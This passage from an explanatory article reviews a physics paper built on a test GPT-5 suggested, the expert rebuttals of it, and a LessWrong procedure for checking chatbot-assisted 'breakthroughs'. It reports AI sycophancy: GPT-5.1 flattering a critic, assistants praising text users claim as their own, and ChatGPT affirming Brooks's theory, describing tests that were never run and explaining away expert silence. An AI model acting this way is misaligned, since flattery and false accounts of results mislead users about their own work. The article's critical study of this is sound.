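In standard quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the state the system is in. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear theories, in which it does. Hsu's paper asks whether such theories are compatible with relativity. According to relativity, observers can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to travel between them. Advancing the calculation at place x and then at place y should therefore give the same result as doing so in the opposite order. GPT-5 suggested using this requirement as a test:

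[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, each δ/δσ describes how the state changes when the calculation moves forward slightly at one place, and the brackets mean the difference between the two orders. Two of the three kinds of theory that Hsu examined failed the test. Weinberg's version passed if measurements at distant places remained independent of each other in a certain mathematical sense, but Hsu argued that they would not remain independent in a nonlinear theory.

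Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the test detects the wrong thing. It rejects theories, linear or not, in which what happens in one place depends directly on conditions elsewhere. But it accepts Weinberg's nonlinear theory, even though Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown some 35 years earlier that the theory would allow signals faster than light.

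Oppenheim uses two observers, Alice and Bob, to explain the problem. They share a pair of particles with opposite spins. In the nonlinear theory, the rule for Bob's particle depends on the average value of its spin, which is 0 before anyone measures it. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, the average for Bob's particle becomes −1 and its rule changes immediately, however far away he is. GPT-5's test leaves out such measurements.

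Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, also concludes that Hsu's central claim is wrong. He finds mistakes in the argument that distant measurements stop being independent, and shows that without these mistakes Weinberg's kind of theory passes the test. Diósi thinks the theory meets relativity's requirement about order even though measurements in it could send signals faster than light, but Oppenheim thinks such signals already put it in conflict with relativity.

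The paper also has defenders. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, doubts the argument against Weinberg's theory but calls GPT-5's idea neat and apparently new. He thinks the test may be most useful against a more recent theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, which they designed to rule out faster-than-light signals but which fails the test. Hsu made the same point in reply to Oppenheim, who accepts that the theory fails. Kajuri also warns that older work casts doubt on the mathematical framework behind the test. Hsu answered that this work concerns changes over long periods, while his test needs only small steps. Hsu's broad claim about nonlinear theories therefore looks doubtful, but the test may still rule out some of them.

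If Oppenheim is right, several models and the journal's reviewers checked the paper without noticing that its test answered a different question from the one in the title. Oppenheim also missed this at first. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he originally called the paper unnecessary but saw no reason to think it wrong, then added a correction after a closer look. He reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper, and recognised it only after he pointed it out.

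GPT-5.1 then told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one". This is weak evidence for his criticism, because a sycophantic model might have said the same about a mistaken one. His linear examples are much better evidence, because another physicist can apply the test to them and see whether they fail.

Hsu himself compares working with models to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius", and he warns that non-experts who use them for advanced research will produce large amounts of subtly wrong work. Other physicists have relied on experts for the final check. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. One OpenAI model proposed a formula, another proved it in 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist who guided Claude Opus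 4.5 through more than 110 drafts of a paper says he needed his own expertise to judge whether the model's work was accurate.

### A reality check for breakthroughs

People who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot often lack that expertise. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers them a three-step procedure.

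1. Give a written account of the idea to a leading model that hasn't discussed it before, with memory and personalisation switched off. Don't say that the idea is yours. Ask whether it is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether its author may have been fooled. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
2. Turn the idea into a precise prediction that could fail, register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly, then run the experiment.
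3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, attach the data, and ask people who know the field for criticism.

There is fairly good evidence for starting with a fresh model. In the New York Times test, Gemini supported Brooks's theory when it joined the conversation partway through, although it had rejected the theory when he described it in a new conversation. Brooks's two attempts with Gemini also suggest that neutral wording helps, though one person's experience can't establish that. Sharma and colleagues tested the advice about authorship more directly and found that assistants gave more favourable feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it.

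A fresh model is much better at catching obvious nonsense than subtle mistakes, as Oppenheim found. Suppose one claimed breakthrough in a thousand is real, and the model approves 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. A claim it approves then has less than a 1% chance of being real. eggsyntax also advises against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, because its reply may persuade the user to dismiss the criticism. Brooks did take Gemini's answer back to ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory, but he also passed that defence on to Gemini, which rejected it.

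The case for registering a prediction comes from research unrelated to chatbots. For example, positive results became less common in heart disease trials once researchers had to name their main outcome in advance. Registering a prediction also gives people a chance to notice that their theory is too vague to predict anything. A reader of the post objected that scientists do plenty of good work without a hypothesis or an experiment, such as building instruments or explaining existing results. He would rather ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would use any exception to avoid testing their ideas.

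The experiment also has to happen outside the chat. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT answered with accounts of successful tests. He would have learned more by asking a stranger to encrypt a short message, then trying to read it himself.

eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from the experiment. A proof assistant can do some of the same work there, though an amateur may need help to check the formal statement.

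Experts can find mistakes that models and journal reviewers have missed, as Oppenheim and Diósi did, but few have time to read a stranger's theory, so eggsyntax asks for a short account with the evidence attached. If nobody replies, the author learns almost nothing about whether the theory is right. ChatGPT told Brooks that the experts were silent because his findings were so serious, but they may never have read his messages.
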